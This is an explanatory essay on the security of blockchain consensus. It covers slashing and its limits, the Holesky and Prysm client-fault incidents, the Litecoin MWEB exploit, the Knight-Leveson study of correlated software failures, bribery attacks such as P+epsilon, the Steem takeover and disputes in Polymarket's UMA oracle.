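Buterin and Griffith argue that proof of stake offers "strictly stronger security incentives" than proof of work, because the penalty can be much larger than the rewards for mining. This is a good answer to the problem Budish raised, that an attacker can pay for only an hour of computing power and keep the machines. If validators with a third of the September stake voted for two conflicting histories, they could lose 14.6 million ether, or about $30 billion.

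*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* explains that an open network needs both a proof that it works below some threshold and an economic argument that attacking it would be prohibitively expensive. Slashing supports the economic argument, but only for attacks that leave evidence that validators contradicted themselves.

Censorship leaves no such evidence. Suppose validators with 60% of the stake refuse to build on any block that contains payments to a certain company. They each sign one vote per epoch, so no two of their signatures conflict. If the other 40% resist by staying on a branch that includes the payments, they appear absent on the censors' branch. The leak there penalizes them by draining their deposits, and after about two weeks the censors can finalize alone.

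Even if there is evidence, it has to be included in the chain, and an attacker with a majority can leave it out like any other transaction. *Bitcoin Staking* (2024) points out more generally that identifying guilty validators doesn't ensure that they are slashed. Buterin and Griffith expected honest validators to respond by starting a minority branch that includes the evidence, and users to prefer that branch.

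Slashing also comes after the harm. An exchange that has paid out on a reversed deposit doesn't get its money back, because the protocol destroys the attacker's ether instead of giving it to the victim. The threat of slashing works best against attackers who own the stake they vote with. A thief who breaks into a staking company's servers risks only the deposits of the company and its customers.

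Former validators may no longer have a deposit to lose. The 2017 paper proposed holding a departing validator's deposit for about four months, so that others could still submit evidence of misconduct. Once the deposits are returned, a group that used to hold two thirds of the stake could use its old keys to sign a different history, starting from when it held that stake. Software that has been online regularly will ignore this history, because it never reverses a block it has recorded as finalized. A new user can't tell which history came first, and has to get a recent checkpoint from a source they trust.

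The last resort is for people to agree on which chain to use. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* suggests that the community could abandon an attacker's chain, even a finalized one, and remove the attacker's validators or destroy their deposits. Abandoning the chain might also undo payments between honest people, and those who had profited from it might resist. The threat of this response discourages attackers, but carrying it out depends on users, exchanges and developers trusting one another's judgment. Penalties therefore reduce how much people have to trust the validators, but some trust is still necessary.

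### Recovering from a dishonest majority

Ethereum's users could avoid some of this damage by accepting payments more cautiously. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Sridhar, Zindros and Tse, 2023) proved that a protocol can remain safe while most validators are corrupt and regain liveness once most validators are honest again.

In their method, users help spread the evidence. Suppose any message reaches everyone within ten seconds. Alice's exchange receives a history with enough signatures to count as settled and immediately passes it on. It then waits ten seconds and accepts the history only if no conflicting one has arrived. By then everyone else has received this history too, so no honest user will later accept one that contradicts it. Anyone who sees a conflict stops accepting new transactions.

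The new method keeps the system safe even if 99% of the validators are corrupt, and keeps it running as long as more than half are honest. A corrupt majority can freeze the system at any time by signing two conflicting histories. Earlier results had suggested that a system this safe couldn't tolerate any validators trying to stop it, but those results assumed that users don't relay messages.

Restarting the chain is harder. Alice may have accepted a payment just before she learned of the conflict, while Bob learned of it earlier and stopped before accepting the block that contained the payment. An attacker can claim to have accepted the rival block, and Bob cannot tell whether to believe Alice or the attacker.

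Sridhar and colleagues solve this by making users wait longer than validators. Honest validators bookmark a history after ten seconds without a conflict, and users accept it only after thirty. By the time any honest user accepts a payment, every honest validator has bookmarked a history that contains it. Once most validators are honest again, they exchange their bookmarks and restart from the longest history that most of them support. That history includes everything honest users had accepted.

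The result depends on several conditions:

- Messages must arrive within a known time.
- Users must pass on the evidence they receive.
- Someone outside the protocol has to remove enough corrupt validators to restore an honest majority.
- Everyone must receive a truthful announcement of when the recovery starts and which validators remain.

The method can also be added to protocols with a one-third threshold, such as Ethereum's finality rule. These protocols would keep their usual protection when messages are slow, and would stay safe against a larger share of corrupt validators when messages arrive on time. If messages are slow and more than a third of the validators are corrupt, safety can still fail, as expected from the proof by Dwork and colleagues.

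### Who controls the stake

In June 2022, Lido, a service that stakes ether for its customers, had 32% of all staked ether, Fortune (2022) reported. That was almost enough to block finality. By June 2026 its share had fallen to 20.7%, according to the research firm Four Pillars. Its deposits had more than doubled to 8.6 million ether, but other stakers' deposits had grown faster.

The exchanges Coinbase, Kraken and Binance together had about 30% of the stake in June 2026, according to Will Shannon, who manages Lido's relations with its operators, in Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026). Shannon has an interest in making Lido's competitors look more dangerous, and the exchanges' shares are hard to check from outside. In March 2025, Coinbase disclosed that it ran 11.42% of the stake, Cointelegraph reported. An outside count that July gave it only 6.9% and attributed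 19% of the stake to unidentified validators, according to ForkLog's *Lido’s Share in Ethereum Staking Drops to 25%* (2025). Some of Coinbase's validators were probably among the unidentified ones.

The company Bitmine has since become another large holder. It owned 4.9% of all ether in November 2026 and had staked most of it, according to *Bitmine’s ETH Treasury Hits 4.9% of Supply Amid Staking Risks* (Jones, 2026). About 36.3% of all ether was staked at the time, according to *Staked Ether (ETH) Reaches 36.32% of Supply in Latest Ethereum Reading* (EconoTimes, 2026), so Bitmine held up to 13.5% of all staked ether.

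If these figures don't overlap, Bitmine and the three exchanges could probably block finality together. With Lido, they might have as much as 64%, just short of the two thirds needed to finalize alone. But the figures come from different months, and the exchanges may run validators for other large holders, in which case some ether would be counted twice.

These totals treat Lido as a single participant, although it doesn't run the validators itself. It has about 700 operators, and 34 professional ones run around 88% of its stake. On average, each of those 34 runs about half a percent of all staked ether. Coinbase, by contrast, is a single company that reported 120,000 validators.

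The operator is the right unit to count for an attack that uses the validators' signatures. A thief or a government would have to compromise or coerce Lido's operators one by one, but could get all of Coinbase's validators through Coinbase. An exchange can vote with coins it holds for others, as exchanges did in the 2020 takeover of the Steem blockchain, so it makes little difference that Coinbase's staked coins belong to many customers.

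Control of Lido as a whole also matters, though its effects would be slower. Holders of Lido's token vote on how the service is run, including which groups of operators it admits. Someone who captured that vote might be able to direct new deposits to operators of their choice. Shannon argues that an attack by Lido would mainly hurt its own customers and operators, but as with mining pools, that wouldn't deter an intruder.

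Counting by operator therefore greatly reduces the concern about Lido but leaves the exchanges' 30% almost unchanged. Even this count can overstate how independent the votes are, because operators with different owners may run the same faulty software.

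## When the honest majority shares a fault

A software fault can make many validators cast the same wrong vote without any attacker. Operators rarely look at the blocks themselves, so everyone who runs the faulty program may make the same mistake. Strictly speaking, these validators commit Byzantine faults and aren't honest, but nobody has corrupted them. An auditor who checks only who owns them won't find the problem.

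### Client software

Separate teams write Ethereum *clients*, programs that follow a common specification, and no single client is the official one. Each validator relies on two of them. The *execution client* processes transactions and checks that a block's contents obey the rules. The *consensus client* exchanges votes with other validators and works out which branch is ahead. According to *Eclipse Attacks on Ethereum's Peer-to-Peer Network* (2026), operators can freely combine execution clients such as Geth, Nethermind, Erigon and Besu with consensus clients such as Prysm, Lighthouse, Teku, Nimbus and Lodestar.

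The damage from a fault in a client depends on how much of the stake uses that client and on whether the fault stops validators from voting or makes them vote for something invalid.

| Client's share of the stake | If the client stops voting | If the client accepts an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one third | Finality continues | Its validators follow a dead end, and the others finalize the valid branch |
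| One third to two thirds | Finality stops | The network splits, and neither branch can become final at first |
| More than two thirds | Finality stops | The invalid branch can become final |

### Holesky, February 2025

Holesky was a public test network where developers and staking companies tried out new software using worthless ether. On February 24, 2025, at 21:55 UTC, it activated an upgrade called Pectra.

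People become validators by sending ether to a program called the deposit contract, whose address differs between networks. Under Pectra, execution clients need the right address to recognize and list these deposits. Geth, Nethermind and Besu had the wrong one for Holesky. According to EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident*, clients either defaulted to an address of zeros or used the main network's. In notes on an Ethereum Foundation website, the Geth team says it had not set the deposit addresses for Holesky or for Sepolia, another test network.

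Six minutes after the Pectra upgrade on Holesky, a validator proposed a block that contained a deposit but had an empty deposit list. Geth, Nethermind and Besu were checking the wrong address for deposits, so they didn't detect the omission and accepted the block. Erigon and Reth rejected it, and the chain split. Seri-Levi writes in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that developers found the cause within an hour. By then, most validators had voted for the invalid branch.

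ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* describes that evening from the perspective of the team that develops the Lodestar client. ChainSafe ran validators with about 6% of Holesky's stake, all using Geth. An unrelated bug had taken many of them offline, and the team hurried to repair them so that the upgraded chain could become final. At 22:44, validators with 65% of the stake were voting for the invalid branch, just short of the two thirds needed to justify it. The repaired validators then voted for it too, which may have carried it past that threshold, and the branch became justified with 71%.

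Justification is one step short of finality. Once developers understood what was happening, some switched off their validators to keep the invalid branch from becoming final. The Lighthouse team acted early, and ChainSafe followed at 23:24. The branch never became final, partly because these operators stopped voting for it even though their software had selected it.

### Why honest validators could not switch back

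Developers soon released fixes for the three faulty clients. Validators running the fixed software recognized the block as invalid, but they had already signed votes for the branch containing it.

Suppose checkpoint 10 is the last one that both branches treat as justified. On the invalid branch, checkpoint 11 becomes justified too, and a validator votes for the link from 11 to 12. No checkpoint after 10 is justified on the valid branch, so to support that branch after the repair, the validator has to vote for a link that starts from 10 and might go to 13. This vote surrounds the earlier one, so the validator can lose part of its deposit. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* calls this a "majority fork trap". The validator could vote safely once a later checkpoint was justified on the valid branch, but justifying one takes votes from two thirds of the stake,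 and most of the stake is in the same position.

Validator software normally protects its owner by refusing to sign conflicting votes. On Holesky, this safeguard kept repaired validators from voting for the valid branch. Three days after the split, only about 10% of the stake was on that branch, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025). Validators could still propose blocks there without casting a forbidden vote, but *Holesky Incident Debrief Notes* records only four to eight blocks per epoch at one point, out of a possible 32.

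The votes also misled computers that had no part in the original mistake. A consensus client that is catching up follows the branch with the most votes without first checking its transactions, and it ignores any branch that lacks the justified checkpoint. Computers running Lighthouse therefore got stuck on the invalid branch. Lighthouse's and Lodestar's developers each added a setting that let operators name the invalid block, so that the software would ignore it and everything built on it.

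The lack of finality made recovery even harder. Software normally discards old branches once a checkpoint becomes final, but without one it had to keep thousands of them. Lighthouse's disk use grew from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte, and computers that had reached the valid branch kept running out of memory and crashing.

On February 28, developers asked operators to switch off their slashing protection together and accept the penalties, which would at least remove the trapped validators from the network sooner. EthStaker's *Holesky invalid block* (2025), a page of instructions for validators, had told them to leave the protection on because slashings were adding to the instability, but now told them to remove it. CoinDesk's *Ethereum’s Holesky Hits Finality After 2 Weeks as Pectra Testing Continues* (2025) reported that finality returned on March 10, after almost two weeks.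 By the earlier leak formula, a validator that was absent the whole time would have lost about a quarter of its balance.

One participant in the developers' call objected that this rescue could never work on the main network, because stakers would not agree to have most of the staked ether slashed. That seems right. The protocol penalizes validators that share a fault and then correct it together as if they had conspired, and its penalties rise when many validators are slashed at once.

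If operators had divided Holesky's stake evenly among the five execution clients, the three faulty ones would have held 60% of it. The network would still have lost finality, but the invalid branch would have fallen short of the two thirds needed for justification. ChainSafe has since planned to run all five in equal numbers.

An even split among clients doesn't help when they all have the same fault. On March 5, 2025, Ethereum's Sepolia test network switched to the Pectra upgrade and began producing empty blocks. Its deposit contract had issued a record of an unexpected size, and the Geth team says its client treated every such record as an error. The Ethereum Foundation's *Sepolia Pectra Incident* (2025) reports that operators of all five execution clients had to upgrade, and that the main network's configuration ruled out this fault there.

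### Prysm, December 2025

On December 4, 2025, a shared fault overloaded nearly all computers running Prysm on Ethereum's main network. *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, traces the overload to votes that referred to a block from the previous epoch, sent by computers that were probably out of step with the network. To check such a vote, Prysm replayed blocks to reconstruct an old state of the chain. Some machines were doing this more than 700 times at once and could no longer answer their validators in time.

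Participation fell to about 75%. Over 42 epochs, or four and a half hours, 248 of 1,344 slots had no block, and validators missed about 382 ether in rewards. The network kept finalizing blocks because finality requires only two thirds of the stake. The protocol chooses proposers at random, so the 18.5% of slots without a block suggest that roughly a fifth of validators ran Prysm. Operators could fix the problem by changing a setting, and participation was back above 95% by 7:12 UTC, less than three hours after the developers announced the fix.

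A similar overload had stopped finality in May 2023. Prysm had only about 33% of the network then, but Teku struggled with the same kind of old votes, and participation fell as low as 30.7%. Lighthouse's developers had chosen to drop such votes, so their client kept working and helped the network recover. Offchain Labs acknowledges that this was the better choice that day, but says it could have done harm if the network had really been split. A client that handled old votes as Prysm did would have failed too, even if it had been written separately.

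Offchain Labs warns that the December fault would have caused a temporary loss of finality if it had occurred in a client with more than a third of the network. Lighthouse was already well above that share. Eight days after the incident, one estimate put it at more than 56%, possibly because some Prysm operators had switched to it. Operators who leave a faulty client for the most popular one protect their own income but make the next fault in the popular client more dangerous.

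Estimates of client shares vary a lot. The table compares a snapshot in *Client diversity* (2025), a page on Ethereum's website, with a later count in Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics*.

| Consensus client | *Client diversity*, October 2025 | Ethernodes, around June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 42.7% | 54.7% |
| Prysm | 30.9% | 21.2% |
| Teku | 13.9% | 9.3% |
| Nimbus | 8.7% | 6.3% |
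| Lodestar | 2.7% | 4.1% |

Ethernodes counts computers rather than stake, and one computer may run a single validator or thousands. *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* measures stake more closely by examining block proposers. During 2025, the share of slots whose proposers used only Lighthouse rose from 26% to 39%, while the share for Prysm fell from 28% to 14%. All these sources put Lighthouse above one third, so a fault that took it offline would probably stop finality.

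According to Ethernodes, the execution client shares are 39.5% for Geth, 27.2% for Nethermind, 14.6% for Reth, 11.5% for Besu and 4.7% for Erigon. No single client is near two thirds, but Geth, Nethermind and Besu, which failed together on Holesky, add up to 78%. If stake is split roughly the same way, a repeat of that mistake on the main network could finalize an invalid block.

### Litecoin, April 2026

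Proof-of-work miners can also extend an invalid branch because of a software fault, as happened on Litecoin, a currency similar to Bitcoin. An optional private section of Litecoin's ledger, called MWEB, hides the amounts people pay. When someone spends a coin from this section, the software has to check that the details they supply match that coin. According to the post-mortem by Litecoin's developers, the software did this when it received a transaction or built a block, but not fully when it accepted a block from another miner. A miner could therefore include an invalid payment in a block, and everyone else would accept it.

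The developers discovered the flaw on March 19, 2026, and found that someone had already used it. The attacker had used a coin worth at most 1.2 litecoin to move 85,034 litecoin, worth about $4.8 million at late-April prices, out of the private section. The developers privately gave the major mining pools a corrected version and had them block any attempt to spend the money. The attacker eventually returned it for a bounty of 850 litecoin.

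On April 25, someone tried the same attack again. Miners with the corrected software rejected the block, but a second bug then stalled many of them. Some of the data in the private section can change without changing the block's hash. The corrected software stored the bad data under that hash, which caused the commands miners use to submit new blocks to hang. Miners who hadn't upgraded accepted the invalid block and built on it until their branch had 13 blocks.

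At the normal rate, 13 blocks take about 33 minutes. These took more than three hours, according to The Block's *Litecoin rewrites three hours of history* (2026), so the miners who produced them probably had less than a quarter of the usual hashrate. They were ahead only because the other miners had stalled. The upgraded pools then set their software to reject the bad block, shared valid blocks with one another and mined until the valid branch overtook the invalid one.

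Computers with the corrected software rejected the invalid branch because it broke a rule, even while it had more work behind it. Computers with the old software accepted both branches as valid and followed the one with more work, so they switched to the valid branch only once it had more.

Services that swap coins between blockchains lost money in the meantime. NEAR Intents paid out 7.79 bitcoin for 11,000 litecoin that disappeared with the invalid branch, a loss of about $600,000. THORChain lost a much smaller amount on a swap of 10 litecoin. A correct validity check would have protected them, but waiting for a few more blocks would not have. They may not have had the correct check, because the emergency versions in March had gone only to miners. The Litecoin Foundation initially blamed a "zero-day", which usually means a flaw unknown to the developers, but the developers had known about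 this one for five weeks. Keeping it secret gave them time to recover the stolen coins but left other users exposed.

The invalid block from March is still in the chain. By the time the developers noticed it, everyone's software had accepted it and miners had built many more blocks on top of it, so the developers wrote an exception for it into the new version. Software can reject an invalid block even when a majority of the hashrate supports it, but people decide which rules the software checks.

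### The Knight-Leveson experiment

Different teams wrote the three clients that failed on Holesky, in three different programming languages. Engineers had long hoped that such programs would fail independently. In *N-version programming*, first proposed in the late 1970s, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. If failures are independent, two of three versions will rarely be wrong at the same time.

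In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Nine were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The students could use any reference books but were not allowed to discuss the project with one another.

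Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. The researchers used different tests for each program, because using the same tests might have filtered out mistakes the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, and the run counted as a failure if any of them was wrong.

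Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, compared with less than one expected under independence. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

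Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Others, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be either 0 or 180 degrees and tested for only one. All the common mistakes in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so shared teachers or talk among classmates can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people into the same error.

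Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment had used student programmers, a small problem, a casual development process and too little testing. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than the programs in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates were available. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience had made mistakes that coincided with those of a student with no professional experience. The critics had not tested statistically whether failures in their latest study were independent, but a NASA-led group ran such a test on 20 programs from four universities. The group,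 which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent.

The objection about size is stronger. The programs had a few hundred lines each, and Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other problems. They also did not conclude that voting is useless. On average, groups of three programs failed on 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for single programs. But if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the groups would have failed on about 0.0001%.

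Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't settle whether versions of a system fail independently when the system must almost never fail. American aviation authorities, for example, expect critical systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Testers would have to run such a system for about 114,000 years, on average, to see one failure, and even longer to learn whether two versions tend to fail together.

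Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Working from the original specification, systems from several companies produced 48 programs, in three programming languages, that passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the calculated circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains all three.

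Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful, although most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program that had failed 10,469 times. The published totals fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. If so, 38% of single programs have this fault, and 31% of groups of three still give the wrong answer on those inputs because at least two members share it.

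Knight and Leveson recommended deliberately looking for common causes of failure, as hardware designers do, instead of relying on chance to make programs different. After Holesky, an Ethereum developer proposed that all execution clients use a single format for settings such as the deposit contract's address. A single format would make a team less likely to enter a wrong address, but if the teams also copied the settings from one file, an error in that file would reach every client.

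## Bought, borrowed and bribed votes

A bribe gives voters a reason to support a wrong result knowingly, which a software fault does not. Nakamoto expected a miner with a majority to follow the rules because an attack would endanger its future income. That reasoning doesn't apply to someone who pays others for a majority for an hour.

### Paying miners and validators to attack

Besides renting machines, an attacker can open a mining pool that pays members more than their work is worth. Honest pools would lose money if they matched the offer. The attacker can also put the bribe on the blockchain by starting a rival branch with coins that anyone who extends it can collect. These payments are valid only on that branch, so if it loses, the attacker pays no bribe and the miners earn nothing for their work. *Smart Contracts and Bribes* (Bentham's Gaze, 2018) discusses contracts that let miners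 and the briber deal without trusting each other.

Suppose an attacker wants to reverse a $10 million payment that is six blocks deep. Each block reward is worth $250,000, and miners will switch sides for 3% more than they would earn honestly, which is an extra $45,000 per six blocks. The miners who found the six existing blocks would lose $1.5 million, so they might offer counter-bribes up to that amount, but the attacker could outbid them and still make a large profit. Only the recipient has enough at stake to offer counter-bribes that would make the attack unprofitable, and it would have to notice the attack in time.

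Miners as a group would suffer if users lost confidence in the currency, which is probably the best explanation for why nobody is known to have attacked Bitcoin this way. But an individual miner gets the whole bribe and bears only a small part of the damage. Budish had estimated the cost of bribing miners by what they would lose if the attack succeeded. Newman showed in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) that the true cost can be much lower.

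Dividing control among many owners makes a majority harder to steal but can make it cheaper to bribe. For example, suppose 1,000 miners each own machines that would lose $100,000 in value after a successful attack. A single owner of all the machines would want at least $100 million to take part. But if each miner's decision changes the chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points, taking part costs that miner $100 on average, and the attacker can bribe them all for little more than $100,000 in total.

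Ethereum's validators can take bribes too. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents working contracts that pay validators to vote for a competing branch, to influence the random choice of proposers, or to leave the network. Each validator that leaves increases the attacker's share of the remaining stake. The best bribe for leaving is 9.23 ether per validator, by the paper's calculation.

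An attacker with 30% of the stake would reach one third, enough to block finality, if a seventh of the other validators left. At the stake level of September 2026, about 137,000 validators would have to leave, assuming each has 32 ether. Bribing them at 9.23 ether each would cost about 1.26 million ether, or $2.6 billion at the November price. Depositing more ether instead would require about $4.5 billion, but the attacker would still own that ether, unlike the ether paid in bribes.

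### The P+epsilon attack

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe that costs the briber nothing if it works, and credits the idea to Andrew Miller. The target was SchellingCoin, a proposed method for bringing facts about the world onto a blockchain. People vote on a question, and those who agree with the majority earn a reward, P. Voters who expect the others to tell the truth therefore have an incentive to tell it too.

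Suppose 101 people vote on whether a candidate won an election she lost, and P is $10. A briber publicly promises $11 (P plus an "epsilon" of $1) to everyone who votes that she won, but only if that answer loses the vote.

| Your vote | Most others vote truthfully | Most others vote falsely |
|---|---|---|
| True | $10 | $0 |
| False, without the bribe | $0 | $10 |
| False, with the bribe | $11 | $10 |

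With the bribe on offer, voting falsely pays more whether most of the other voters choose the true answer or the false one. If the other 100 voters split evenly, your vote decides the result and you earn $10 either way, so voting falsely never pays less. If everyone reasons like this, the false answer wins unanimously, the system pays the usual rewards, and the briber owes nothing. At most 50 people can be on the losing side, so the briber only has to convince voters that it could pay $550.

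Even a voter who is sure the attack will fail has a reason to vote falsely, because they expect $11 for a false vote and $10 for a true one.

Buterin pointed out that proof of work has the same structure, because miners earn a reward only if their block is on the winning branch. A briber can promise slightly more than the block reward to anyone who mines on its branch, payable if that branch loses. For six blocks at $250,000 each, the briber would need a little over $1.5 million in reserve, regardless of what the miners' machines cost. In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, a follow-up published the next month, Buterin wrote that an attacker large enough to succeed pays nothing, and that other miners then have a reason to join the attack.

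The attack works only if voters care about the payments and not the consequences of a wrong verdict, and trust the briber to pay. The briber must also be able to see how each person voted. If 51 of the 101 voters tell the truth regardless of money and the other 50 accept the offer, the briber pays $550 without changing the verdict. Buterin suggested that proof of work may have survived because enough miners are altruistic to make attackers unsure of winning.

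### Making bribes more expensive

Paul Sztorc proposed requiring voters to put down a deposit, with those in the minority losing more of it the closer the vote is. If each voter in the example deposits $1,000 and those in the minority lose all of theirs in a close vote, the briber must promise each false voter more than $1,010 and have over $50,500 in reserve instead of $550. A successful attack still costs nothing, but fewer people can credibly promise that much.

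In a system of appeals, the voters in each round could decide who deserved a reward in the previous round. If people expect later voters to reward the truth, a briber has to corrupt those later rounds as well. But a briber who actually pays the voters in one distant future round gives voters in the round before it a reason to cooperate with the briber, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the current one.

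Voters could also try to exploit the briber by agreeing that each will vote truthfully with a probability of 60%, so that the truth almost certainly wins and the other 40% or so collect the bribe. But each voter would then expect almost $11 for a false vote and almost $10 for a true one. Each would do better by always voting falsely, so the agreement would collapse.

*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that even the basic scheme may resist the attack somewhat. Suppose a rival promises $11 to truthful voters if the truth loses. Everyone then wants to be in the minority, and one of the bribers has to pay no matter which side loses. The attack is no longer free, but the verdict depends on which briber people expect to win.

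The forum post also mentions paying voters in a token that would presumably lose value if people stopped trusting the verdicts. This gives someone who holds a tenth of the tokens a good reason to protect the system's reputation. The incentive is much weaker for a small holder, whose vote rarely decides anything, for the reason Newman gives.

Users who reject a verdict can split the system and continue with their own version, as users of the Steem blockchain did in 2020. This works better for a record that people can copy than for a bet, because the money at stake can be paid out only once.

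### Steem's borrowed votes

The Steem blockchain kept the records of Steemit, a social network. Steem's token holders elected *witnesses*, who produced the blocks. According to *SteemOps* (2021), each user could vote for up to 30 witnesses, and the top 20 were in charge. *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) explains that each vote was weighted by the voter's stake plus the stake of anyone who had named the voter as a proxy.

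Each of a user's votes carried the full weight of their stake, so seats were not proportional to support. If one group with 30% of the stake backed 20 candidates and another with 25% backed 20 others, the first group would take all 20 seats.

In early 2020, the entrepreneur Justin Sun acquired 30% of Steem's tokens. According to *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024), a survey of attacks on systems governed by token holders, the witnesses noticed the purchase and froze the tokens. Sun and the witnesses then fought over who would fill the 20 witness seats. In March, exchanges including Binance and Huobi decided the contest by staking coins their customers had deposited and voting for Sun's candidates, who replaced the elected witnesses. Later that month, part of the community copied the ledger to a new blockchain, Hive, without Sun's stake.

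The exchanges voted with coins that customers had deposited for trading. The software let whoever held the keys vote, so the exchanges' votes were valid. The takeover didn't require anyone to be corrupt in the strict sense used for protocols. The old witnesses were not simply victims, since they had used their own majority to freeze coins that someone had bought. The split gave the old witnesses' supporters a network they could accept, but it didn't restore the old one, and users had to decide which of the two to trust.

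### How UMA settles a bet

UMA, which settles disputes for the betting site Polymarket, is the closest recorded case to a paid panel ruling on questions of fact. Polymarket users trade shares that pay $1 if a given statement about the world turns out to be true. A program on a blockchain holds the money but can't access information from outside the blockchain, so it relies on an *oracle*, a service that supplies that information.

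Polymarket's *Resolution* sets out the procedure:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone can dispute the proposal within two hours by putting down the same amount. If nobody does, the market pays out.
3. A first dispute leads to a new proposal. If someone disputes that one too, the question goes to the holders of UMA's token.
4. The holders debate the evidence for a day or two and then vote for about 48 hours, with weight in proportion to their tokens.

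Few questions get that far. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) found 1,604 disputes across 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that for the questions that do, the winning answer counts as correct by definition, so nobody checks the vote independently.

Manipulating the vote can be very profitable. Once most people know the truth, shares in the wrong answer cost almost nothing. Someone who buys a million shares at two cents each spends $20,000 and receives $1 million if that answer wins the vote.

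### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, Polymarket traders were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The two countries were still negotiating and had not reached an agreement when someone proposed "yes" as the outcome. Others disputed the proposal, but UMA's voters confirmed "yes". The chance implied by the price of a "yes" share rose from 9% on March 24 to 100% the next day, according to *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*.

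Many reports blamed one large holder. ForkLog relayed a post in which the journalist Colin Wu said this person had cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, or 25% of the votes. CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) used blockchain data to find about 1.3 million tokens in a wallet called BornTooLate.eth, which made its owner one of the five largest voters. If 5 million tokens were 25% of the votes, 1.3 million were about 6.5%. Both figures could be right if the person had other accounts, but the 25% is secondhand and less reliable.

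Even a quarter of the votes is not a majority, so at least a third of the remaining votes must also have gone to "yes". Some voters may have misread the evidence, and others may have expected "yes" to win and wanted to be on the winning side, as in Buterin's example. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

The sum at stake was also smaller than the $7 million in the headlines, which was trading volume and counts a share again each time someone resells it. CoinDesk reported that the largest winner made about $55,000 and the largest loser lost about $73,000. BornTooLate.eth's tokens would have cost over $2 million, and the owner had started buying them more than a year earlier. A 3% fall in their price would have cost the owner more than the largest winner gained. Profit from this one market is therefore a weak explanation for the vote, unless the voter had spread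 bets over many accounts.

Polymarket said the market had resolved "against the expectations of our users and our clarification". It refused refunds because it didn't consider this a market failure, but promised to work with UMA to prevent a repeat. UMA's supporters replied that the oracle had worked as intended. It had followed its procedure, since the token holders voted and the program paid out according to the result, but the verdict was wrong.

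In two other disputes, the right answer was less clear, and an honest panel could have divided. A few months later, a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July had over $200 million in trading volume. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. UMA's voters chose "no". Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, report that UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur rejected claims of manipulation. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement was "permanent", according to Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*.

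### Voters who also bet

A Wall Street Journal analysis of UMA's voters, published in May 2026 and summarized in The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026), found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* reports that nine wallets cast roughly half of all votes over three years.

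The one-in-five figure doesn't mean that a fifth of the verdicts were corrupt, since a voter who had bet may have held few tokens or voted truthfully. The figure may also miss some cases, because voters can bet from accounts that nobody has linked to them. An ordinary court would remove a judge who had bet on the case, but UMA can't reliably do the same when it doesn't know who its voters are.

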